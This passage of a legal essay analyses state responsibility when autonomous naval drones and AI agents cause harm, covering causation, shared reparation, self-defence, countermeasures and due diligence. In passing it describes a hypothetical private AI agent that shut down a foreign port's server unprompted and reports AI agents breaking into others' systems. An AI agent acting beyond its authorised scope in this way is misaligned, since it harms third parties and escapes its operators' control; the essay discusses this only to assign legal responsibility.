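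Buchan stretches foreseeability a long way here. A government may know that a system is unpredictable without any idea that it will attack a hospital. Holding the government responsible for the attack anyway comes close to the strict liability he says he wants to avoid. He says openly that he wants to prevent an accountability gap, and reports of agents acting without instructions make it harder for any government to claim surprise. But for the least predictable systems, his conclusion rests more on that policy aim than on what anyone could have foreseen.

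### When the next link is a machine

State A could argue that its warning shots hit nothing and that State B's response was a new intervening act. Many national legal systems accept this argument when another person makes a free and deliberate choice. If a shopkeeper leaves a knife on the counter and a customer picks it up and stabs someone, the shopkeeper is not usually liable for the stabbing, because the customer decided to use the knife.

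B's drones made no comparable choice. They detected incoming fire and launched their missiles, as B had trained them to do. People on B's side chose that rule months before A's drones fired, so their decision did not come between the shots and the missiles. It was already part of the situation when A's drones fired, much as a gas leak is when somebody lights a match. B is still responsible for its rule, but the rule does not relieve A of responsibility.

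A would have a better argument if B's drones had needed an officer's approval to fire. An officer who recognised the shots as a warning and ordered the launch anyway would have made a fresh decision. By automating its response, B may have exposed A to more claims from bystanders, which is odd because A had no say in how B built its fleet.

Under Buchan's approach, it does not matter whether a person or a machine comes next in the chain of causation. The technician's mistake doesn't break the chain if it was foreseeable, and neither does a hacker's deliberate attack. A could cite Leys's point that rivals cannot predict how their systems will interpret each other. That would be persuasive if B's drones had launched missiles because A's fleet changed course, but it is less persuasive about gunfire, because return fire is one of the easiest reactions to predict.

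The International Court of Justice has held a state responsible even for harm that other people freely chose to do. Uganda had occupied Ituri, a district in the eastern DRC, and so had a special duty of vigilance, which it breached by failing to restrain armed groups there. Because of that duty, the Court required Uganda to make reparation for the damage those groups did, except where it could show that its failure had not caused a particular injury. Elsewhere in the DRC, the Court instead asked whether Uganda's support for a rebel group was a sufficiently direct and certain cause of each injury. C's claim against A would be closer to those cases, because A did not control the waters where the drones met.

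### A careful state and a foreseeable accident

Buchan and Deeks reach different conclusions when a state has taken good care. Suppose B's engineers tested the fleet against an ally's drones, hired hackers to attack it and raised the threshold for firing at other drones. The trials showed that, in rare cases, the fleet would still mistake a rival's warning shots for an attack. The engineers could not remove this remaining risk without leaving the fleet defenceless. B deployed the fleet, which met A's drones and mistook their warning shots for an attack.

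Under Deeks's standard, B has a good chance of showing that it did not violate the ban on force, because it did the additional checks she recommends. Those checks would not be a defence under Buchan's standard, because he holds a state responsible for foreseeable harm even if it did everything reasonable to prevent it. B's test reports would show that it knew of the risk.

B would gain nothing by testing less, because Buchan treats nearly everything an untested system does as foreseeable. Precautions can still help a state under his approach if they make the harm so unlikely that a reasonable state would not expect it, which is why strong security helps the victim of a hack. Under Deeks's standard, precautions can excuse a state even when some risk plainly remained.

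Whether Deeks and Buchan disagree therefore depends on the size of the remaining risk. Deeks would hardly call it reasonable to deploy the fleet if it had made this mistake in one trial out of ten, and Buchan could hardly say that B should have expected the mistake if it had happened in one trial out of ten million. They disagree about the risks in between, and most weapons that a competent navy would approve may well carry such risks.

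A court could also use both tests, because Deeks addresses mistaken self-defence and Buchan addresses when a state has used force at all. Against A, B could concede that it used force and plead that its mistake was reasonable. That plea is much weaker against C, because B never mistook the ferry for an attacker, so foreseeability would probably decide C's claim. This division seems fair, because A's shots set off B's mistake and C did nothing to cause it.

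### Several wrongs, one injury

If A and B both broke the law, the next question is how much each owes. Article 47 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. The injured state may hold each of them responsible, but it cannot recover more in total than the damage it suffered. A state that pays may seek a contribution from the others.

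This rule suits states that act together. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, for example, administered the Pacific island of Nauru through a joint authority, so the authority's conduct was an act of all three. Nollkaemper and colleagues also mention two soldiers from different countries who operate one tank and unlawfully kill a civilian. A and B instead acted separately and against each other, and their acts led to a single injury, so C cannot rely on Article 47 alone.

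The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 31 is more useful to C. The Commission wrote that practice and case law "do not support the reduction or attenuation of reparation for concurrent causes", except where the victim was also at fault. A wrongdoer should repair the whole injury unless part of it had a separate cause. The main example is the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. Another state had laid the mines, and Albania had failed to warn the ships. The ICJ did not reduce what Albania owed because of the other state's part.

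The Guiding Principles make this a general rule. Each state whose wrongful act contributed to an indivisible injury must make full reparation, unless its contribution was negligible. A state that pays in full may then recover part of the money from the others. The drafters' main reason is that a victim should not have to prove how much damage each state did when it is certain that together they did all of it. They can also cite Judge Bruno Simma, who compared national legal systems in a 2003 opinion and concluded that this kind of liability is a general principle of law.

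But the Principles are scholars' proposals, and some court decisions point to the opposite conclusion. After the Srebrenica massacre, relatives of about 350 men sued the Netherlands because its peacekeepers had not let the men stay in a UN compound. A Dutch appeal court awarded 30 percent of the loss, its estimate of the men's chance of survival had they stayed, and the Supreme Court reduced this to 10 percent. Both courts applied Dutch law. The European Court of Human Rights has also divided compensation unequally between two responsible states. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020), a response to the Principles, argues that they make matters more complex. But it deals with their rule on a single wrongful act, which would not apply to A and B.

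The closest precedent for the ferry comes from the war in the DRC. Ugandan and Rwandan troops fought each other in the Congolese city of Kisangani, and a UN mission estimated that 1,700 people were injured between 5 and 10 June 2000. Of the two invading states, only Uganda was a party to the case. For other damage that several states or armed groups had caused, the DRC asked Uganda to pay 45 percent, a figure meant to match the share of Congolese territory under Ugandan influence. The Court found no basis for this figure in law or in fact. It also held that Uganda could not escape all responsibility just because the damage had other causes.

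The Court said that one state may sometimes have to repair the whole damage, while in other situations a court should divide responsibility among those involved. It did not explain how to tell these situations apart. For the people injured in Kisangani, the Court said it was "not in a position to apportion to Uganda a specific share", and it included their injuries in a lump sum for all harm to people. Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* gives the total award as $325 million. Because the Court used lump sums, it is unclear whether Uganda paid for all of the Kisangani injuries or only some. The judgment therefore allows the full reparation that the Guiding Principles require, but does not make it the general rule.

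### Whom C can sue, and for how much

C's claim against B is fairly simple once the court finds that hitting the ferry was wrongful. B's missile caused the damage under every test of causation. Under the Commission's approach, the fact that A fired first does not reduce what B owes C.

The claim against A is harder, because A must have committed a wrong of its own. Nollkaemper and colleagues argue that lawful conduct does not become unlawful because it combines with another state's wrong. A's use of sonar was probably lawful. If its warning shots were lawful too, as the US Navy's handbook suggests, A owes nothing, even if B's response was easy to foresee. C would therefore argue that the shots were an unlawful threat or that A deployed its drones carelessly. C would also have to show that A owed the relevant obligation to C as well as to B. Deeks's conclusion that A acted unreasonably would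 support the argument about carelessness.

A might then argue that B's missile did all the damage, so the court should treat the injury as B's alone. Under the Guiding Principles, this argument works only if B's act was the single necessary and sufficient cause. A's shots were also necessary, and nobody can trace a particular part of the hull damage to A. A's contribution was not obviously negligible either. The Principles give minor logistical support for another state's large operation as an example of a negligible contribution, and A contributed much more than that by firing the first shots.

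The amount C can recover depends on what the court finds. The split in the third row is only an illustration:

| Finding | Claim against B | Claim against A | Most C can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B committed a wrong | $100 million | Nothing | $100 million |
| Both did, and each owes full reparation | Up to $100 million | Up to $100 million | $100 million |
| Both did, and the court divides the loss 70 to 30 | $70 million | $30 million | $100 million |
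| Neither committed a wrong | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

If both states pay, C receives the same amount whether or not the court divides the loss. The division matters if one of them, say B, refuses to pay or never comes before the court. C could then recover the whole loss from A under a rule of full reparation, but only $30 million under the division in the table. An excuse would protect only the state that has it. If A successfully pleaded force majeure, B's conduct would still be wrongful.

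C's own conduct could reduce the award under Article 39, which requires a court to take account of a victim's wilful or negligent contribution to its injury. Sailing past is not negligent, even though the ferry would have been safe in port. But if its captain had ignored a warning to keep clear, the court could award less than $100 million. Article 39 would matter more in A's claim against B for its sunken fleet, because A's engineers had programmed their drones to fire in response to noise. The article contains no formula, so the judges would decide the size of the reduction.

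If B paid C in full, it could ask A for a contribution. This has some precedent. Australia settled Nauru's claim in 1993, and Britain and New Zealand then contributed to the cost. B would have to justify the share it wanted, and the Guiding Principles suggest looking at fault, foreseeability and how remote each state's contribution was. Some treaties set out in advance how states divide the cost, but none covers armed drones at sea. B could at least argue against A that A's drones fired first, although that argument did not help it against C.

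## Whether the side that was hit may lawfully strike back

C can wait for a court to decide how much each party must pay, but A's government must soon decide whether its navy may attack B. So far, nobody has chosen to fight. If A bombs the base that B's drones came from, that will be a human decision, and B will say it is the victim of a deliberate attack. The strike may therefore turn an accident into a war, and the law permits such strikes less often than an angry public would expect.

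### What self-defence requires

To rely on Article 51, State A must show that there was an armed attack and that its response is necessary and proportionate. The International Court of Justice applied these conditions in *Nicaragua*. The Charter also requires a state to report its action to the Security Council immediately, and the Court held that a failure to report may be evidence that the state did not believe it was defending itself.

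Self-defence does not include punishment. The United States claimed that it acted against Nicaragua to defend El Salvador. The International Court of Justice held that the action was unnecessary because it began months after El Salvador's government had beaten back the rebels' main offensive.

A would have the same difficulty. Its drone fleet has already sunk, and bombing B's port would not save it. A could reply that B's drones are still at sea and will fire on anything that shoots in their direction. If B could not recall them, A might be entitled to sink any that threatened its ships, but that threat would hardly justify an attack on the port. If B recalled them and could show it, A would have little left to defend itself against.

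Automation could remove the chance to notice that the danger has passed. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, observed that most automated response systems then in service were fixed defences that only dealt with incoming threats. They expected machine learning to enable systems that could draw on a state's entire armed forces and launch counter-attacks. If A had connected its missile batteries to such a system, the system might strike B's port after the fleet was lost, before any officer had asked whether the strike was necessary.

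A also has no right of self-defence against an act of lawful self-defence. An American tribunal at Nuremberg stated this rule in 1949. The rule prevents both sides from fighting lawfully at the same time, and it is easy to apply when everyone knows who attacked first.

### Whether an accident can be an armed attack

In *Nicaragua*, the Court separated the gravest uses of force, which are armed attacks, from less grave ones. They differ in "scale and effects", and a "mere frontier incident" is not an armed attack. A state can therefore suffer unlawful force without gaining a right to use force under Article 51. The United States disagrees and maintains that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence.

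The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award, Jus Ad Bellum* (2005) applied the distinction to the start of a war. On 6 and 7 May 1998, small Eritrean and Ethiopian patrols clashed near the town of Badme, on a disputed and unmarked border. Eritrea said eight of its soldiers died. On 12 May it sent at least two brigades, with tanks and artillery, to take the town, and it later argued that this was self-defence. The Commission rejected this claim because border encounters between small infantry units are not armed attacks, "even those involving the loss of life". It held Eritrea liable for the invasion without deciding on whose territory the first clashes took place.

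This is harsh on a state whose soldiers have just died. Opinio Juris' *Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission Finds Eritrean Liability for Start of Conflict* (2005) offers as a reason that some skirmishes may pose too small a threat to call for any response beyond the fighting itself. On that reading, a patrol under fire may lawfully shoot back, but its government may not send brigades five days later. Critics have complained that the award treats this contested point too briefly.

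The loss of A's whole fleet is materially more serious than a patrol clash, though nobody died. Leys doubts that states should treat destroying machines like killing soldiers, since they buy the machines partly to keep soldiers from dying. But the UN's 1974 definition of aggression includes attacks on another state's "land, sea or air forces", and a navy's drones are part of its forces. Sinking all of them could probably count as aggression if B had ordered it.

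It is less clear whether the sinking qualifies without an order. The leading case concerns American attacks on Iranian oil platforms during the Iran-Iraq war. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged tanker, and injured six of its crew. In April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, which injured ten sailors. The United States blamed Iran both times and destroyed oil platforms in response.

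In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice (2003) rejected the American claim of self-defence. The United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile that hit the tanker or laid the mine. Even if Iran had fired the missile, it would have done so from more than 100 kilometres away and could not have aimed at that tanker specifically. The United States also had not shown that an earlier mine, which struck another American-flagged ship, was laid "with the specific intention of harming" that ship or other American vessels.

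This wording suggests that an accident cannot be an armed attack. *Nicaragua* gives some support to this reading, because the Court found it hard to classify several border incursions without knowing their circumstances or "possible motivations". But William Taft, then the US State Department's legal adviser, objected in 2004 that requiring specific intent would favour states that attack indiscriminately. Most of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts also thought intention irrelevant to whether a cyber operation is an armed attack, but added that the victim of an unintended attack would find it hard to show that a forcible response was necessary.

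The Tallinn majority's position seems the most workable. A government under fire cannot know what the other side intends, and it should not have to let missiles land while it investigates. Once the firing has stopped, evidence of an accident becomes very important, because a state that did not mean to attack is less likely to do so again. *Oil Platforms* is weaker authority for an intent requirement than the quotation suggests, because the Court had several other reasons to rule against the United States.

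C's position resembles that of the United States after the *Sea Isle City* was hit. C's ferry was hit by a missile that nobody had aimed at it, so the Court's wording would deny C any right to respond with force. A has a stronger case on this point, because B's drones did aim at each of A's drones, although no officer told them to.

Leys makes a more radical argument from *Nicaragua*, where the Court said that sending armed bands into another country can be an armed attack but supplying weapons to rebels cannot. If an autonomous weapon is only a weapon, he argues, a strike that no human commanded might not be an armed attack at all. This stretches the judgment, because the Court was discussing a state that gives weapons to somebody else, whereas B's navy used its own. Leys also says the Court has repeatedly suggested that naval mines do not amount to armed attacks, but in *Oil Platforms*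 the Court left open the possibility that mining a single warship might be enough.

His other proposal, which has a firmer basis, is that courts could treat minor strikes by autonomous weapons like the clashes near Badme. The state responsible would have to pay compensation, but its victim could not respond with force. That rule would suit an exchange of shots between a few drones, but it would be harder to defend if the machines had sunk a crewed ship.

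### When both sides claim to be the victim

A and B can each give a consistent account of the encounter. A says that it gave a warning and B responded by destroying A's fleet. B says that A opened fire and B's drones defended themselves. The two governments agree on nearly every fact but disagree about how the law classifies A's warning shots. The table omits the possible defence of reasonable mistake.

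| If A's warning shots were | Could B lawfully sink A's fleet? | Could A then lawfully strike B? |
|---|---|---|
| not a use of force | No, unless a real attack was imminent | Only if the sinking was an armed attack and A had to stop a further one |
| force, but less than an armed attack | No, under the International Court of Justice's approach | Only on the same conditions |
| an armed attack | Yes, as far as this was necessary and proportionate | No, unless B went too far and A still had to defend itself |

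If the US Navy's handbook is right that warning shots are not force, B's missiles were the first use of force and A has the stronger case. A's shots might still have been an unlawful threat, but a threat does not entitle the other side to open fire unless an attack is imminent.

In the second row, both states act wrongfully. *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, in the *Oil Platforms* case, would allow a state to take limited and proportionate defensive measures even against force that falls short of an armed attack. B could use this argument to justify disabling the drone that fired. B would struggle to justify sinking all the drones, because the shots had missed and no crew was in danger.

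B can succeed only on the third row, and even there it has to explain why its drones did not withdraw. *Oil Platforms* shows how a court might assess scale. The American response to the mine was part of an operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates. The Court found the operation disproportionate to the mining of one warship, which was badly damaged but did not sink, and on which nobody died.

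The third row seems the least likely. Shots that hit nothing are much less serious than the fighting near Badme, so B probably had no right to sink the fleet. But that does little to justify a strike on B's port. In every row, such a strike depends on A needing to stop a further attack, and nothing in the encounter suggests that B was planning one. Who started the exchange will matter a great deal for compensation.

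### Firing before the other side does

During a crisis, a government may be tempted to let its machines fire before it is attacked. Leys accepts, as many lawyers do, that Webster's *Caroline* test allows force against an imminent attack that leaves no time to deliberate. Others think Article 51 rules this out, because it refers to an attack that "occurs". The practical danger is that the signs of an imminent attack, such as troops moving towards a disputed border, are also common in crises that end peacefully.

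Leys argues that a court should ask only whether an attack was really about to happen. Investigators can interview a soldier about what she saw, but they cannot reliably learn from a complex AI system why it fired. He relies on *Oil Platforms*, where the Court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective". The state claiming self-defence must also prove the facts. It may be unable to do so if its drone dived onto the target and destroyed its own records, so he would require such weapons to transmit their data before firing.

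His rule is that some weapons should take a first hit before firing back, because machines are worth less than human lives. Suppose a swarm of aerial drones is patrolling a border when a missile battery's radar locks on to it. The swarm calculates that the missile would destroy 5 to 10 percent of its members. The drones may dodge, but they may not fire at the missile or its launcher until the missile has exploded, unless the attack threatens human life.

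The rule suits a large swarm of cheap drones, which can lose a few and carry on, much better than a small, expensive fleet, which could lose everything at once, as A did when B's first salvo sank all its drones. A rival could also exploit the rule by destroying a few machines at a time. Even so, losing some hardware is far less harmful than starting a war by mistake, and a state could limit the rule to peacetime patrols.

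Leys proposes two further safeguards for weapons that have lost contact with their commanders:

- A very low-frequency radio signal, which carries little data but can reach submerged vehicles, could tell them whether the two states are at war.
- If no confirmation of hostilities arrived within a set time, such as 72 hours, the weapon would switch to a defensive setting and stop hunting for targets.

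These measures would also weaken A's argument that it must attack B's remaining drones because nobody can restrain them.

Attributing an attack to error can make it easier for a government not to retaliate. Leys gives the example of June 2019, when Iran shot down an unmanned American aircraft and President Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" officer might have done it by mistake.

### The missile that hit Przewodów

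On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing about 90 missiles at Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in the Polish village of Przewodów, a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. In an early news report, an American intelligence official said that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, blamed Russia and called for action.

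Poland put some military units on higher alert and summoned the Russian ambassador, but it did not claim a right to use force. It considered asking for formal consultations within NATO. President Biden said the missile's trajectory made it unlikely that it had come from Russia. The next day Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile and that they had no sign of a deliberate attack. Poland then dropped the idea of consultations.

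The investigation removed the case for force in about a day, because the evidence pointed to an accident by Ukraine, a friendly state, rather than an attack by Russia, as many people had suspected. NATO leaders still held Russia ultimately responsible because Ukraine had been defending itself against a Russian bombardment, but that was a political judgment and not a claim that Russia had attacked Poland.

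Poland lost nothing militarily by waiting, because no second missile was on its way. A would be in much the same position after losing its fleet, and would have no deaths to answer for at home. But its investigators would have a harder job. Polish experts could collect fragments from a farm, whereas the remains of A's drones are under water and B has most of the other evidence.

### When an accident starts an armed conflict

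Whether A may use force is a separate question from whether the two states are already in an armed conflict. An armed conflict can exist without a declaration of war, and once it does, the law of armed conflict applies to both sides. Under that law, B's warships and sailors become lawful targets, and captured sailors are prisoners of war. To attack them, A would still need a justification under the law on the use of force.

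According to the 2016 commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on the First Geneva Convention, even a minor skirmish between the armed forces of two states can start an international armed conflict. This low threshold is meant to protect people as soon as fighting begins. Some lawyers would require more intense fighting. Under the ICRC's general approach, the drones could have started an armed conflict even if their actions were not serious enough to count as an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

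But the commentary excludes situations that result from a mistake, or from individuals exceeding their authority, if the state concerned does not endorse what happened. Under the commentary, the state may still be responsible for the act. The stray missile that hit the ferry fits this exclusion well. The sinking of A's fleet fits it less well, because B's drones did what B had trained them to do. However, B did not want this fight and could say so.

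B's first public statement would therefore have legal consequences. If B said that its drones had misread a warning and that it was suspending their patrols, lawyers could reasonably conclude that no armed conflict had begun. If B congratulated its navy on repelling an attack, it probably could no longer rely on the exclusion. A deliberate strike by A would mean that an armed conflict had begun, since nobody could call that strike a mistake.

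### Countermeasures

A can put pressure on B without using force. The International Law Commission (2001) describes countermeasures as steps that would normally breach the injured state's own obligations but are lawful because they respond to another state's wrongful act. A might suspend B's landing rights under an aviation treaty or freeze money belonging to B's government.

Article 49 of the United Nations text of the Articles on State Responsibility permits countermeasures only against the state that committed the wrong, and only to induce it to meet its obligations, such as stopping the wrong and making reparation. Countermeasures must be temporary and, as far as possible, allow normal relations to resume. The following articles prohibit the threat or use of force and require countermeasures to be proportionate to the injury. A must also ask B to comply, announce its plans and offer to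 negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights before then.

States have long used such measures in ordinary disputes. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal accepted that the United States had been entitled to order a halt to some Air France flights to Los Angeles after France restricted Pan Am's service to Paris. That dispute was much less serious than the sinking of a fleet, but A could use the same method. It could demand that B pay for the drones and change their firing rule. If B refused, A could suspend flights by B's airline.

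The Commission's commentary says that a state takes countermeasures at its peril. If a court later found that B had done nothing wrong, A's suspension of flights would itself be a breach, even if A had sincerely believed in its case. B might also take countermeasures over the warning shots, so the dispute could still escalate. But a government that discovers an error can restore landing rights and unfreeze money, whereas it cannot undo a missile strike.

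Countermeasures also depend on a prior wrong. If sinking the fleet broke no rule, A could take only unfriendly steps that were lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid. A's lawyers would then have good reason to look for an earlier breach in how B tested its drones and prepared them to meet another fleet.

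## The duty to take care before and after deployment

A's lawyers would base such a claim on due diligence, the duty to take the care that a reasonable state would take to prevent harm. In the arguments about mistake, good testing might excuse B for firing at the wrong moment. Under due diligence, poor testing would itself breach the duty, so A or C could complain of it even if a court had decided that nobody used force unlawfully.

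The duty can also cover conduct that is not attributable to any state. A's government took no part when a private security company's AI agent, operating from A, shut down a port in B. B may still be able to argue that A should have prevented the shutdown.

### What the duty requires

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so a state can meet it and still fail to prevent the harm, but it must make a serious effort. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025), a talk to European governments' legal advisers, describes a duty to "deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". Penelope Ridings leads the International Law Commission's new project on the subject.

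The duty arises when a state has power over the source of a risk and either knows of the risk or could anticipate it, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. How much the state then has to do depends on how serious and urgent the danger is, what technology exists and what the state can afford. If B's navy learned that its drones sometimes fire at fishing boats, it would have to act that day, but it could take longer to respond to a report that they sometimes lose their way.

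To show a breach, the claimant compares what the state did with what it could reasonably have done at the time. The claimant has to name an available measure that the state failed to take, but doesn't have to prove that an official wanted the harm.

### From a Confederate warship to the climate

*La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings, 2024) traces the idea to nineteenth-century disputes over neutrality and the treatment of foreigners. In the best-known dispute, a private shipyard near Liverpool built a warship for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, in which Britain was neutral. The American minister in London gave the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but officials hesitated, and it had sailed by the time they ordered its detention in July 1862. It took on guns in the Azores and, as the *Alabama*, captured or destroyed more than 60 American merchant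 ships.

In an 1871 treaty, the two governments agreed that a neutral must use "due diligence" to stop anyone from equipping such a ship in its territory if it has reasonable ground to believe what the ship is for. The arbitrators ruled in 1872 that the care had to be in proportion to the danger that a failure would pose to the states at war. They rejected Britain's excuse that its statutes had given it too little power to act, and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. They also held Britain responsible for another raider, the *Shenandoah*, but only from the time it left Melbourne, where it had secretly recruited sailors. A state could therefore become responsible for a ship later, even if it had done nothing wrong when the ship first sailed.

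The main dispute in *Corfu Channel* (1949) was whether Albania knew about the mines in its waters. The ICJ held that a state does not necessarily know about everything that happens in its territory. But a state's control of its territory also makes it hard for a victim to get direct evidence, so the Court was willing to draw inferences. Albania had watched the strait closely, and experts concluded that its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines there. The Court inferred that Albania knew and held that it should have warned the approaching ships. It based this duty partly on a broad rule that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

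The *Bosnian Genocide* judgment (2007) went further, holding that Serbia's duty to prevent genocide arose as soon as it learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The duty also applied outside Serbia's territory, because it depended on how much influence Serbia had over the Bosnian Serb forces. Serbia could not defend itself by showing that its efforts would have failed, since several states acting together might have succeeded. The Court found that Serbia had breached the duty but awarded no compensation, because nobody had shown that Serbia's efforts would have averted the massacre at Srebrenica.

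*Pulp Mills* (2010) shows how the duty applies to ordinary administration. Uruguay had authorised two mills on a river it shares with Argentina. The Court said that a state must make suitable rules and enforce them, which includes monitoring private companies. If a planned industrial project may do significant harm across a border, general international law requires an environmental impact assessment beforehand, and the state must keep monitoring the effects once the plant is running. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations by not notifying Argentina as a treaty between them required. It did not find that the operating mill had unlawfully polluted the river. Argentina received a declaration of the breach but no compensation.

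The ICJ gave its fullest account of due diligence in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. As Ridings explains, the Court described due diligence as a standard whose content depends on the circumstances and can change over time. A court should consider scientific and technological information, international rules and standards, and each state's capabilities, but should make the final assessment objectively. The Court also called the standard "stringent" and held that a state can be responsible for not regulating private companies' emissions.

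### One general duty or many particular ones

Lawyers still disagree about where this duty comes from. Some think every state has a general duty not to let its territory be a source of harm to others, whether the harm comes from mines, smoke or software. Others think due diligence is only a standard for how hard a state must try to comply with a particular rule, such as the duty to prevent pollution or genocide.

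Whether due diligence is a general duty or only a standard could decide B's case over the port. If it is a general duty, B would need to show that A carelessly allowed the company's agent to damage B's rights. If it is only a standard, B first has to find a rule that required A to prevent this kind of harm, and no treaty on AI agents contains one.

*Corfu Channel* favours the general duty, and many governments cite it when they explain how international law applies in cyberspace. But in the genocide case, the ICJ expressly declined to set a rule for every duty to prevent. Its climate opinion called due diligence a standard of conduct, but also placed the duty to prevent environmental harm within the broader principle from *Corfu Channel*. Ridings (2026) asks in a Cambridge lecture, *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, whether the Court allowed for a general duty or confined due diligence to the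 narrower role of a standard of conduct. The opinion can support either answer, but the narrower one is safer as a statement of what the Court has decided, since it only had to settle what states owe one another on climate change.

The International Law Commission took up the topic in 2025. Ridings's first report, of March 2026, reviews the history and lists the questions still to settle. She presented it on 29 June, and members debated it until 6 July (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026). The Commission completed its chapter on the topic on 28 July without sending any draft rules to its drafting committee. States therefore have no agreed text to apply, and the work is likely to take years.

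Mario Oyarzábal (2026), an Argentine member, in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, treats the duty not to allow harmful activities as the broad foundation, the prevention of environmental harm as a specialised version of it, and due diligence as the test for whether a state has complied. He also warns against using environmental law as a template for other fields, because its detailed procedures may not suit them. French and Stephens (2014), in *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, set out to discover whether the standard is similar across fields, but Oyarzábal says that the group ended for lack of a workable method.

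Discussion of this duty has barely touched on AI. The outline of Ridings's report in the International Law Commission's *Due diligence in international law* does not mention it, and neither does Oyarzábal's speech, although he discusses cyberspace at some length. But CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes a report in which the UN's human rights office tells states to check AI systems for human rights risks from design to operation, especially in high-risk public and military uses. Such checks would help people whose rights a system threatens more than they would help two navies that have lost drones.

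### A private AI agent that harms people abroad

In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, Talita Dias of the non-profit Partnership on AI writes that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy software agents in their territory. She says this duty of due diligence covers harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to governments, whether the agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it.

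"Arguably" is the right word, because the support in existing law varies from one precaution to the next. In the case of the security company, A might have taken five:

| Precaution | What A could have done | Nearest legal support |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Required a permit for agents that can act on other people's networks without approval | The Commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm, which require prior authorisation for hazardous activities |
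| Testing | Made the company test how its agent chooses targets before releasing it | The impact assessment in *Pulp Mills* |
| Monitoring | Required logs and reports of serious incidents | The duty to monitor private operators in *Pulp Mills* |
| Shutdown | Ordered the company to stop the agent, under a law that lets officials enforce the order | The *Alabama* award |
| Warning | Told B as soon as it learned what the agent was doing | *Corfu Channel* |

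The last two have the firmest basis. If B tells A's government that an agent in A is attacking its port, A must do what it reasonably can to stop it. After the *Alabama* award, A could not easily answer that its officials had no legal power to intervene. In 2021 a UN expert group on cyber security likewise said that a state should take feasible steps once it is aware of a wrongful operation from its territory or another state has notified it in good faith. UNIDIR notes that this norm is voluntary, and that the group ruled out a duty to monitor all activity on a state's networks.

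But a shutdown order may come too late. The agent disabled the server within moments, and B could not have called anyone before its cranes stopped. Only licensing, testing or monitoring could have prevented the damage, and these duties have weaker legal support because they come mainly from environmental law. The 2001 articles, for example, cover activities that cause harm through their physical consequences, such as running a chemical plant. They may not cover a program that sends commands to a foreign server, even if a crane then drops a container.

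B could reply that A should have anticipated the danger. Oyarzábal points out that due diligence has long covered what a state ought to have known as well as what it knew, and that courts can expect states to know more as technology improves. After OpenAI's agents broke into other people's systems in July 2026, a government that hosts AI developers can hardly call such behavior unimaginable. Still, a government can know that agents sometimes do this without knowing that a particular company's agent will. That general knowledge supports a duty to have general rules, such as compulsory testing, but it does not make A responsible for every agent that causes harm despite those rules. Dias herself accepts that state responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm and may not extend to an agent's unpredictable actions.

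Her own recommendations include testing before and after release, systems that detect failures, and limits on what an agent can do. She also wants states to make their critical infrastructure more resilient. A's lawyers may use that last point against B, asking why one server was running the cranes of a whole port.

### Vague standards, poor states and small harms

A duty to be reasonable does not specify how many tests an official must order. Ridings observes that the ICJ called the standard stringent without explaining what it requires beyond an ordinary one. Her 2026 report maintains that the climate opinion has clarified the factors courts should consider, but Papadaki's *In a general manner* finds that the passage making this claim does not clearly identify them.

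This objection is much stronger for borderline cases than for obvious ones. Britain lost in 1872 because it ignored good evidence for too long, and Albania lost in 1949 because it did nothing. A court would not need a precise formula to hold a government responsible for leaving an agent running for a week after three complaints. For AI, the uncertainty is greatest before anything has gone wrong, because engineers disagree about how much testing is enough. Agreed technical standards would help, because the ICJ considers international standards when it assesses whether a state took enough care.

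The second difficulty is that states differ in what they can do. A rich state with its own AI testing institute can examine an agent that a small state could not even identify. A duty that ignores this difference would be impossible for the small state to meet, but one that fully adjusts for it would make the victim's protection depend on where the company chose to run its servers, and would give companies a reason to move to states with lighter duties. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered the same danger in deep-sea mining. It declined to give developing states generally lighter duties when they sponsor mining companies, partly because companies from rich countries might set up there to escape stricter controls. That reasoning applies well to AI companies. A state that cannot supervise a dangerous agent can at least refuse to license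 it, which takes few resources. Oyarzábal adds that states may need to help one another to meet the standard.

In environmental law, the duty covers only significant harm, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* similarly requires serious adverse consequences. Closing a port for a week probably qualifies. An agent that costs each of 100,000 small businesses abroad $50 is a harder case, because it does $5 million of damage but no single victim loses much. Some governments told the ICJ in the climate case that the general duty has no such threshold. Some threshold seems necessary, because without one states would have to prevent every minor harm that crosses a border, but a court could reasonably add up small losses with a common cause.

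The duty can cover a risk even when its probability is low. In a resolution on the environment beyond national borders, the Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, counts a small chance of disaster as a risk of harm. The 2001 articles do the same. If states applied that definition to weapons, a navy could not dismiss the risk of its drones starting a war just because it was unlikely.

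### What a state owes for its own weapons

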